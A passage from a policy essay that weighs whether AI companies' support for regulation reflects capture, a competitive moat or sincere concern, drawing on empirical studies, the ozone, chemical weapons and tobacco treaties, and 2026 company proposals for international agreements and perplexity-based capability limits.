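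How the team chose the articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent of the experts' articles and 5 per cent of the Reuters ones. These figures don't measure how common the practices are. Reuters reports what is new and public, so it usually wouldn't cover a routine meeting between a lobbyist and a legislator's staff.

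The categories were also hard to apply. Before discussing their answers, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for 35. For example, one coder saw "economic coercion of government" in a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up, and the other did not. They dropped that label after deciding that coercion requires an explicit threat. Such discussions correct mistakes, but a different pair of coders might have settled on different answers.

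Several of the 27 mechanisms fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. For example, a company that infringes copyright breaks a rule but leaves it in place. Birhane and colleagues reply that repeated unpunished violations can change the law in practice. This is plausible, but showing it would require evidence about enforcement over time.

News coverage records contacts and arguments better than it explains decisions. An article can show that an executive met a minister and called a law red tape, and that the minister later used the same phrase, but usually not what the minister would have done without the meeting. This makes it hard to tell when governments have adopted the industry's framing, one of the most relevant mechanisms on the list, because a minister who dislikes regulation may have held that view for decades.

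Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address whether the mechanisms affected regulation, and that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. In a public summary, however, they report "249 cases fitting capture patterns", which a reader could easily mistake for 249 cases of capture. The number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. Companies may have been exerting more influence by then, but Reuters may also have had more such stories to report because a new American administration had just taken office, with Elon Musk in a prominent role.

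### Immature science as a reason to wait

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies use protective technology to influence the law. They use the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. As an example of avoidance, they describe a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Neither company could read the other's customer records, which supported an argument that privacy law did not apply. Google still learned which advertisements worked.

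Yew and Judge argue that safety testing can help change the law. In their account, a company publishes a policy promising precautions if its tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. It then presents these tests as rigorous science, and legislators may conclude that the company is already managing the risks. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to deprive a larger one of fuel.

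Companies have also argued that the same science is too young to support a law. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic called the "nascency" of AI evaluation a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the government that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. Calling tests too immature for legislators to rely on is in some tension with citing them as strong evidence of safety, though a company could reasonably do both if it thinks its tests are useful but that writing them into law would be harmful.

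A company's later conduct helps show whether it was only stalling when it argued that the science was too immature for stricter rules. Anthropic did ask for stricter rules in 2026, so it had delayed that request rather than avoided it. A company that never says what evidence would be enough to justify such rules deserves more suspicion.

Yew and Judge chose company statements to illustrate a theory rather than sampling them systematically, so their examples don't show how often companies argue this way. They also don't claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone. An evaluation can catch a dangerous model and also help its developer argue against a law.

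### What companies tell regulators in writing

American agencies often invite public comments before they act. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used these comments to test the idea of information capture, in which an industry that knows far more than its regulator could gain control by supplying so much technical material that nobody else can keep up or check it.

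The researchers collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. After they removed very short comments, duplicates and unusable files, 2,664 of the 13,698 comments remained. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared its output with a hand-labelled set. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Business comments contained fewer citations than those from any other type of organisation, whereas they should have contained the most if companies were flooding regulators with evidence. Only individuals cited less. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as business comments, those from civil society groups 2.3 times and those from trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses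 relied mostly on websites.

The researchers concluded that public comments alone provide little evidence of information capture. They also found industry's thin sourcing hard to reconcile with its calls for "evidence-based policymaking". Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

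Citation counts are a limited test of information capture, because a frontier company's main advantage is what it knows about its own unreleased models, and it can describe an internal test without citing anything. The interviewees in 2024 were also more worried about companies withholding information than about companies supplying too much. Nine named information management as an important channel, while one mentioned overload. The 709 business comments came from companies of every kind, so the averages may not describe OpenAI or Google.

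### Did policy change because a company asked?

Showing that companies influenced a rule requires comparing what they requested with what the government adopted. Tran and colleagues could not do this because many of the proposals they studied have not led to regulation.

Researchers have made such comparisons for other kinds of federal rule, with mixed results. Tran and colleagues report that early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence on final rules, while later ones by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that it did. Computational studies of large numbers of comments have found at best weak associations between commenters' requests and the content of the rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text in response.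 Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love attributes to the agencies' need for a record that will stand up in court. Measuring an industry's influence by how often an agency mentions its comments would therefore exaggerate that influence.

These results may not apply to frontier AI, because most binding rules on it have come from legislatures, not agencies. An agency has to consider the comments it receives before it issues a rule, while a legislator can adopt or ignore a company's wording without explaining why.

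Yew and Judge come closest to comparing what a company asked for on AI with what it got. In its 2021 response to the draft EU AI Act, Google asked legislators to clarify that the law did not cover open-source software. Google got much of what it wanted, since the final Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under certain other provisions.

But in the same response, Google also asked for the law to give priority to privacy-enhancing technologies, arguing that developers using them would be unable to satisfy some of the draft's requirements on datasets. The final Act has no explicit exemption for such technologies. Depending on which of the two requests one looked at, Google would seem either to have written the law or to have been ignored. Other companies and open-source developers also wanted an exemption for open source, so legislators might have included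 one even without Google's request.

A convincing study would start with every request a company made, including those that failed. It would record who else asked for the same thing and when the text changed, and look for drafts, messages or testimony from the officials who changed it. The record on SB 1047 comes closer to this standard than any of these studies, because Anthropic's requests and the later amendments are public. But people still disagree about whether the amendments made the bill worse for the public, so it isn't clear that Anthropic's influence amounted to capture.

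The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the experts agreed much less on the other goals, such as innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. Most did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured by early 2024, although many worried about how much influence industry had.

### Fear of weak rules or of strict ones

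Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Two of those three doubted that companies were doing this. One said AI developers had no reason yet to seek rules that would keep out competitors, because they had not successfully commercialised their products. The other, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

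The first of these reasons no longer applies, because Anthropic now has large revenues. The second still applies to start-ups that want to train a frontier model from scratch, but much less to companies that adapt open-weight models. If Wei and colleagues repeated their interviews now, more experts might mention competition.

According to the former congressional staffer, a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new compliance costs and its competitors have to catch up. The disclosure laws in California and New York fit the aim of avoiding new costs well, but they fit the aim of making competitors catch up less well, because they leave small developers largely or wholly exempt.

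The news study also suggests that industry influence favours weak rules. Birhane and colleagues found arguments supporting the industry's position in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15 per cent). Others appealed to national interest, competitiveness or self-regulation. Ng and LeCun accused the companies of saying that AI is so dangerous that only licensed companies should build it, but this was not among the 11 recurring arguments in the study.

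That absence is only modest evidence, however, because the coders' list includes playing down the risks of AI but not exaggerating them. The coders would probably have counted a company that asked for a licensing law to shut out its rivals under "lobbying", and the totals would not distinguish it from a company trying to defeat the same law.

The view that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors has more support from theory. In a 2025 article, Thomas Metcalf argued that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. Longterm Wiki's *analysis in AI & Society*, which reproduces his abstract, lists barriers that hurt smaller developers among the harms he foresees. According to Dickinson, Metcalf's reasons are that the technology changes quickly, that the companies know more than their regulators, and that a few companies hold most of the resources.

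Metcalf's conditions make capture more likely, but they would help a company to weaken a rule just as much as to turn it against competitors. A regulator that depends on Anthropic or OpenAI to understand a model could approve the model too easily, or impose tests that only those companies know how to pass.

Together, the empirical studies favour the view that the industry as a whole wants weak rules, but they are not fully independent. Wei and colleagues and Birhane and colleagues both draw on investigations by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, and both cite the case of Cédric O, a former French minister who later worked with Mistral. They may agree partly because they used the same reports.

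The studies are also a poor guide to any single company's conduct. Birhane and colleagues' "Big AI" includes OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, and their totals do not separate these companies. If most of them oppose strict rules, the totals will look much the same whether or not one of them wants such rules.

None of the studies was designed to test whether the companies' calls for regulation are sincere. Wei and colleagues deliberately left out influence that might benefit the public. One of their experts thought that some companies put public safety first, and a think-tank leader said that companies with more selfish aims can co-opt the positions of those that genuinely support regulation.

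## What happened when industries backed or resisted earlier treaties?

Rules on frontier AI are too new to compare their results with what the companies wanted. Three older treaties, on ozone-destroying chemicals, chemical weapons and tobacco, have been in force long enough for that comparison. If a company's commercial interest in a rule were enough to make the rule bad, the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, which industry came to support, should have turned out worse than the tobacco treaty, which industry fought.

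### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

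DuPont lost that first dispute. Consumer companies began to drop CFCs from spray cans in 1975, and the federal government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers kept their aerosol market while American producers were left with too many factories. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. According to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), DuPont then led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986, arguing that any new ones should be international. In the early 1980s the company stopped funding research on substitutes, which customers would not buy while cheaper CFCs were available.

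In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted that production should not rise further, and that September DuPont announced its support for international limits, which broke the industry's united opposition (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*).

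One of DuPont's two commercial reasons for changing sides was that it expected to sell CFC substitutes for five to ten times the price of common CFCs. The substitutes were hard to make, so DuPont would have fewer competitors. But they would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the higher price, because the coolant was a small part of the total cost.

The other reason was fear of rules that applied only in the United States, where DuPont officials expected strict regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, whereas DuPont preferred 20 to 30. A treaty would probably be slower than an American law and would also bind the European producers who had gained from the aerosol ban. DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", which Greenpeace's *Du Pont*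 quotes against the company. DuPont therefore wanted a stricter rule than the world had but a weaker one than it expected at home, which fits parts of both the moat reading and the weak-rules reading.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFCs by half before the end of the century and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. In February 1988 American senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise and stop production. DuPont refused, saying the evidence did not justify severe cuts. A month later, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase them out by 2000. The treaty has since halted 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search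 and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### The dispute over DuPont's motives

DuPont said it had followed the science. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, its executive Joseph Glas wrote that the company's view had evolved with the best available information. Another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had committed to substitutes two years earlier, which left less to discuss in 1988.

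Smith is more suspicious. When DuPont opposed controls, it denied that effective substitutes for CFCs existed. When it wanted a treaty, it said it could develop them, and when critics asked it to stop making CFCs, it said the substitutes were not ready for every use. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* treats DuPont's conduct as a case of raising rivals' costs. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives more credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who persuaded both DuPont and the US government. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the scientists made regulation likely and the prospect of regulation made substitutes worth developing.

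Historians also disagree about how far DuPont had developed the substitutes. According to Dialogue Earth, it patented a process in 1980 for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute. Falkner says DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, while Smith's figure is only $3–4 million a year. If substitutes were ready by 1987, the treaty required little of the industry and is a poor model for harder problems.

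Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. Compared with similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent after the treaty, or by 135 per cent using a different comparison method. They rose gradually, not in the burst one would expect as soon as governments signed if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but most of the work of making them usable came after the treaty, so DuPont was betting more on its research staff than on a product it already had.

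DuPont profited less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning circuit boards at all, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, a family of substitutes that DuPont was counting on. But the industry also got some of what it wanted. Governments rejected compulsory licensing of the new technology to developing countries. Falkner adds that officials largely ignored early warnings about the substitutes the big producers favoured. One family of these, HFCs, turned out to be such powerful greenhouse gases that the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to cut them too. DuPont's interest affected the treaty's details but did not undermine its main result.

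### When self-interest helps

*Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) uses the Montreal Protocol as one of its cases to argue that environmental rules work best when the regulated companies benefit from them. Oye and Maxwell call a situation "Stiglerian" if the companies gain and the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. The companies then defend the rule, so it tends to last. In an "Olsonian" situation, each member of the public gains a little and a few companies lose a lot. Those companies organise against the rule, which makes it unstable. Governments can make an Olsonian situation more like a Stiglerian one by compensating the companies that lose.

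This turns Stigler's complaint into advice for regulators. But a stable rule isn't necessarily a good one. The airlines that Stigler wrote about also defended their regulator, at passengers' expense. The ozone treaty differs because scientists could measure ozone and chlorine in the atmosphere without relying on DuPont, and governments tightened the rules as the measurements showed more damage. Oye and Maxwell's argument explains well why a rule survives, but someone still has to check separately that it serves the public.

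### Chemical manufacturers and the weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A ban that nobody could check would have done little, so inspectors had to be able to enter commercial plants.

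Some American chemical companies made poison gas during the First World War, and afterwards the industry successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify a ban on using it. From 1978, however, the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported a new treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, gives three reasons: the association's members no longer made chemical weapons and had nothing to lose from a ban, they expected better terms if they helped to write the treaty, and opposing it would have looked terrible.

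The negotiators needed help from people who knew how chemical plants worked. Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, had arranged plant visits since the 1970s and brought industry experts into informal talks (IDSA, 2012). After a conference in Australia in 1989, trade associations from several countries met the negotiators regularly. The American association also tested the procedures in seven trial inspections, according to the White House fact sheet *Industry, business support CWC* (Federation of American Scientists).

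In June 1991 the associations asked for more inspections than the draft treaty provided. They wanted random visits to any plant able to make weapons or their ingredients, not only those that handled listed chemicals. This would have served Western companies, which owned most of the listed plants, by shifting some of the burden away from them, but it would also have made cheating in an ordinary factory riskier. Governments accepted only part of the proposal. The United States worried about inspectors visiting sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

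The companies got considerable protection in return. They can cover sensitive equipment during inspections. Plants that make the less dangerous chemicals get five days' notice of an inspection, which can last no more than 24 hours. The U.S. Senate hearing *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records that the treaty also limited inspections of these plants to about 20 a year in the United States. At the same hearing, the association's president, Fred Webber, said that $600 million of trade was at risk if the United States stayed out, because members would restrict trade with non-members. As with CFCs, trade rules gave companies a reason to want their government to join.

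The treaty may have burdened smaller rivals. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the reporting duties to add only slightly to large companies' paperwork but to burden small companies more. The White House, which was campaigning for ratification, replied that more than 90 per cent of the affected companies would do little more than fill in a two-page form each year. If so, the treaty did very little to keep new competitors out of the market.

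Protecting trade secrets did weaken verification, though. In *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, Tucker judged after ten years that the system worked fairly well overall but had serious gaps. The treaty requires spot checks by chemical sampling at some commercial plants, but inspectors rarely took samples there. When they did, they could use software that hid the full results and reported only matches with a list of about 2,000 known compounds. A country could evade this test by making a nerve agent that wasn't on the list, which omitted most of the Soviet novichok agents. An American trade association defended the restrictions, saying full results would reveal manufacturing secrets. Tucker thought this fear was exaggerated because the inspectorate had handled huge amounts of confidential information without a significant leak.

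Industry did not ask for some of the gaps, according to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*. The 1998 American law implementing the treaty let the president refuse a surprise inspection on security grounds, barred samples from leaving the country, and exempted many more chemical mixtures from reporting than industry representatives had informally agreed to. Someone who looked only at the weak law and at who benefited would probably have wrongly blamed industry for these provisions.

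### Why the tobacco treaty keeps the industry out

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, takes the opposite approach. Under Article 5.3, governments "shall act to protect these policies from commercial and other vested interests" of the tobacco industry. Under guidelines that members adopted in 2008, officials should meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and should do so openly. Governments should also refuse draft laws written by the industry, reject voluntary codes offered in place of binding rules, and keep industry employees off their delegations.

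The guidelines are based on the claim that the tobacco industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Cigarettes kill up to half of the long-term smokers who don't quit, so any policy that reduces smoking shrinks the industry's main market, and less intrusive inspections would not resolve that conflict.

The rule is also based on evidence of the companies' conduct. American lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of internal documents. In 2000, a committee of experts used these documents to show that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization, for example by secretly paying its advisers and acting through supposedly independent groups. In 2006, an American judge found that the major companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. While governments were negotiating the treaty, three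 of the largest companies offered voluntary marketing standards, as we would expect if the weak-rules reading is right.

Even in the tobacco industry, a company's support for a rule did not prove that the rule was bad. In 2009 Philip Morris backed an American law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help preserve the leading brand's position. Many health groups also supported the law, forming the kind of alliance between commercial and moral interests that Yandle described.

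### What separates the cases

| Condition | CFCs | Chemical weapons | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Yes, and more profitable ones | Not needed; companies no longer made the weapons | Other nicotine products, still disputed |
| Knowledge that negotiators needed from industry | How soon substitutes could replace CFCs | How plants work and what inspectors could check | Little; independent researchers had measured the harm |
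| Divisions between firms | DuPont broke with the others in 1986 | Few among the main trade associations | Few during the treaty talks |
| Could the product be made safe? | No, but others could do its job | Ordinary chemicals could stay on sale under inspection | No, in the case of cigarettes |

The main difference between the cases is that chemical companies could still prosper after the rule had achieved its purpose, while cigarette makers mostly could not. Divisions between companies helped the ozone treaty, but the chemical weapons ban was achieved without them. Industry's knowledge was useful in both chemical treaties, but it also gave companies a way to protect themselves at the public's expense. Three cases can't show which condition matters most. Epstein and colleagues, who analysed the ozone treaty, suspect that it succeeded because many conditions acted together.

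AI differs from CFCs in ways that make agreement harder. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their frontier models for most of their business. A limit on how fast those models improve wouldn't give the companies a profitable substitute to sell. The closest equivalent is a requirement that models be demonstrably safe, which would favour whichever company could meet it at the lowest cost, much as the ozone treaty favoured companies with research skill. But nobody can measure the risk of losing control of an AI system the way scientists measured ozone, so it would be harder to tell whether such a rule was working or only protecting the company that asked for it.

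The comparison with chemical weapons fails mainly because the chemical companies had stopped making what the treaty banned, while frontier AI companies make the models that an agreement would restrict. Inspectors also had a list of dangerous compounds to look for, whereas testers of AI models are still working out what to test for. Trade secrets are a bigger problem too, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product, but a chemical sample reveals only part of a recipe. The comparison does hold if companies restrict testers to an agreed list of dangers, as the blinded software restricted inspectors, because the tests will then miss whatever isn't on the list.

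Tobacco is the weakest comparison in one respect, because AI has large benefits that governments want to keep. Officials also need AI companies' knowledge, since much of the evidence about unreleased models exists only inside those companies. There is no record of deception by AI companies comparable to the tobacco documents. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI companies have publicised the dangers of theirs. An AI rule copied in full from Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty would have stopped legislators from considering Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047, including those that spared smaller developers.

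Some of the tobacco safeguards would make sense for AI even if the conflict of interest is milder. Governments could publish records of their meetings with the companies, keep company employees off their negotiating teams, and refuse to accept voluntary promises in place of law. They could still question the companies' engineers, provided they had enough experts of their own to check the answers.

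## What does each reading predict for talks on an international AI agreement?

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any treaty limiting frontier AI models. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed forms of international cooperation, and each reading of their motives suggests how they would behave if governments began to negotiate seriously. Companies don't sign treaties, so they would influence one as the chemical manufacturers did, by giving governments drafts, experts and arguments.

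### Proposals for agreements between states

OpenAI's earliest proposal was also its most intrusive. Six days after testifying to the Senate in May 2023, Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The new authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. Open-source models below the threshold would be exempt. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year.

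In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that executives discussed a similar idea with heads of government at the G7 summit in France that June. Altman then described the idea in the Financial Times as a forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give access to the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

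Access to the models would be the incentive to join, much as trade was in the ozone treaty. It would also give the American government, and the companies that supply the models, a good deal of power over everyone else. Altman's summary emphasised standards and analysis, whereas the 2023 essay had emphasised inspection. But he also called for an international body that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". Semafor reported this call alongside the news that OpenAI had filed to go public.

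In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also thought international coordination should become a top priority for governments.

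In his June essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of like-minded democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible rules for testing models, defend each other against hostile uses of AI and refuse to use it for repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would later admit other countries that met its standards, ideally the whole world.

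In his September essay, Amodei added coordination with authoritarian governments as the last step of his plan, "to the extent this is possible", and warned that verifying their compliance would be hard. In November he named China, writing that the United States should seek to coordinate with it on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build it first.

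The Decoder called the coalition "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Toda Peace Institute argued that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance can't be limited to one coalition. It wants a United Nations process on verification, and a body with legitimacy beyond any single bloc that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Toda's objection is strong when the risk is losing control of a model, because a model trained outside the coalition could do as much damage as one trained inside it.

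Amodei's best reply is that a country without advanced chips will struggle to train such a model at all. Anthropic credits export controls with helping to give democracies a substantial lead in computing power. But if the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public closed model by only about three months, that lead has not kept Chinese developers very far behind.

### The argument over limits on capability

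On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his principles for legislation, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* justifies the limits as a way to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

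*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the post, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate about the text of 30 November, but the idea behind it could still become a real limit if someone other than the developer judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

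OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is another way of writing the same number:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

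Pachocki had published OpenAI's own figures a few days earlier, and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because companies would then have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the resulting improvement.

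*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a perplexity limit would have treated them as equals, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, so capability might jump when the limit was lifted.

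Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much such a limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller still, because companies under a real cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

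Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's competitors, and the choice of what to measure could affect which company the limit constrains first. A limit on pretraining would favor a company that is unusually good at reinforcement learning. Technical objections are also a familiar way to delay a rule. But Kaplan's objections imply that a limit should cover more of the training process, which would make it stricter. Both companies also gave up confidential data during the exchange, which a company that was only stalling would have had little reason to do.

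### Deriving the predictions

On the moat reading, a company would want a treaty that binds or excludes its competitors. The strongest open-weight competition comes from China, so an American company that wanted a moat would want Chinese developers either to follow the same rules or to lose access to chips and foreign customers. A company that wanted weak rules would prefer a forum that works by consensus and has no power over anyone, and could cite the talks as a reason for legislatures to wait. A sincere company would want every country able to train a frontier model to take part. An invitation to China therefore fits all three readings if the terms of the agreement aren't specified.

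The readings should differ more clearly on the threshold for coverage. A company that wants a moat should favor a fixed threshold that followers will soon cross, while one that wants weak rules would leave the threshold undefined or set it several generations ahead of its own models. A company that fears what it is building should accept a threshold that already covers its own models and is revised regularly so that the rule doesn't gradually spread to small developers.

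Both the moat reading and the sincere reading are compatible with concern about dangerous open-weight models, but they predict different positions on models that are not dangerous. A company trying to remove a competitor would ask for duties that no open-weight developer can meet, such as a general duty to recall models, and would want them to cover models that are not dangerous too. A sincere company should be content with a test before a model's weights are published, and should accept an equivalent test for its own closed models. The weak-rules reading predicts that a company with closed models would show little interest in rules on open weights, because a power to ban other companies' releases could later be extended to its own. A company that publishes its weights would ask for an exemption.

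Nearly any company can promise to slow down if everyone else does, because the promise requires nothing of it unless the others agree and makes it look responsible in the meantime. The terms it will accept when agreement is close are better evidence of its motives. A leading company that wants to protect its position would accept limits that keep the companies in their present order and resist limits that let followers catch up. One that wants weak rules would endorse limits without a number or a date. A sincere leader would accept a smaller lead in order to slow everyone, although even it might refuse if it thought the followers were much more reckless.

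A company's position on inspection is harder to interpret because it may have good or bad reasons for secrecy. All three readings predict that it would keep foreign inspectors away from its model weights, for fear of theft. But inspectors could learn a lot without seeing the weights, from records of chip use, interviews with staff and supervised tests on the company's own computers. A company that wanted weak rules would limit inspectors to paperwork or insist on choosing them itself. A company that wanted rules to protect it from competition could accept expensive inspections as long as its rivals faced them too. The sincere reading predicts that a company would accept inspectors it had not chosen, because it could hardly expect Chinese developers to do so if it refused.

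Every company would also offer engineers to help write technical standards. A sincere company would want an independent body to make the final decision. A company seeking a moat would try to make its own methods compulsory, so that rivals had to rebuild their processes. A company seeking weak rules would want industry to write standards that developers could adopt voluntarily.

Once governments had agreed on a binding text, the companies would have to decide whether to support it in national legislatures. The moat and sincere readings both predict that they would support ratification, but differ over exemptions for small developers. The weak-rules reading predicts that they would praise the treaty publicly while asking for delays, reservations and a narrow implementing law. The American law that implemented the chemical weapons treaty shows how much a legislature can weaken a treaty at that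 stage, although industry was not responsible for all of the weakening.

| Point | Moat reading | Weak-rules reading | Sincere reading | Fits all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum and membership | China bound, or cut off from chips and markets | Consensus forum without powers | Every country able to train frontier models | Calling for talks that include China |
| Thresholds | Fixed, so followers soon cross it | Undefined or far ahead | Covers the company's present models; regular revision | Covering "the most capable models" |
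| Open-weight models | Duties that open developers can't meet | Silence, or an exemption for its own | Tests before publication of potentially dangerous models | Saying that some releases may carry risks |
| Limits on its own models | Limits that preserve the ranking | Limits without a number or date | Limits that bind soon, even if its lead shrinks | Promising to slow down if everyone does |
| Inspection of its sites | Costly inspections for all competitors | Paperwork, or inspectors it chooses | Inspectors it did not choose | Keeping inspectors away from model weights |
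| Technical standards | Its own methods become compulsory | Voluntary standards written by industry | An independent body decides | Offering engineers to help |
| After a binding text exists | Supports ratification, opposes exemptions for small developers | Seeks delays and a narrow implementing law | Supports ratification and small-developer exemptions, complies early | Praising the text |

### Comparing the predictions with the record

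Talks between the United States and China have so far tested the companies very little. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei applauded the channel, but it requires nothing of Anthropic, so any company could have done the same. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that in China's account, AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary said the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

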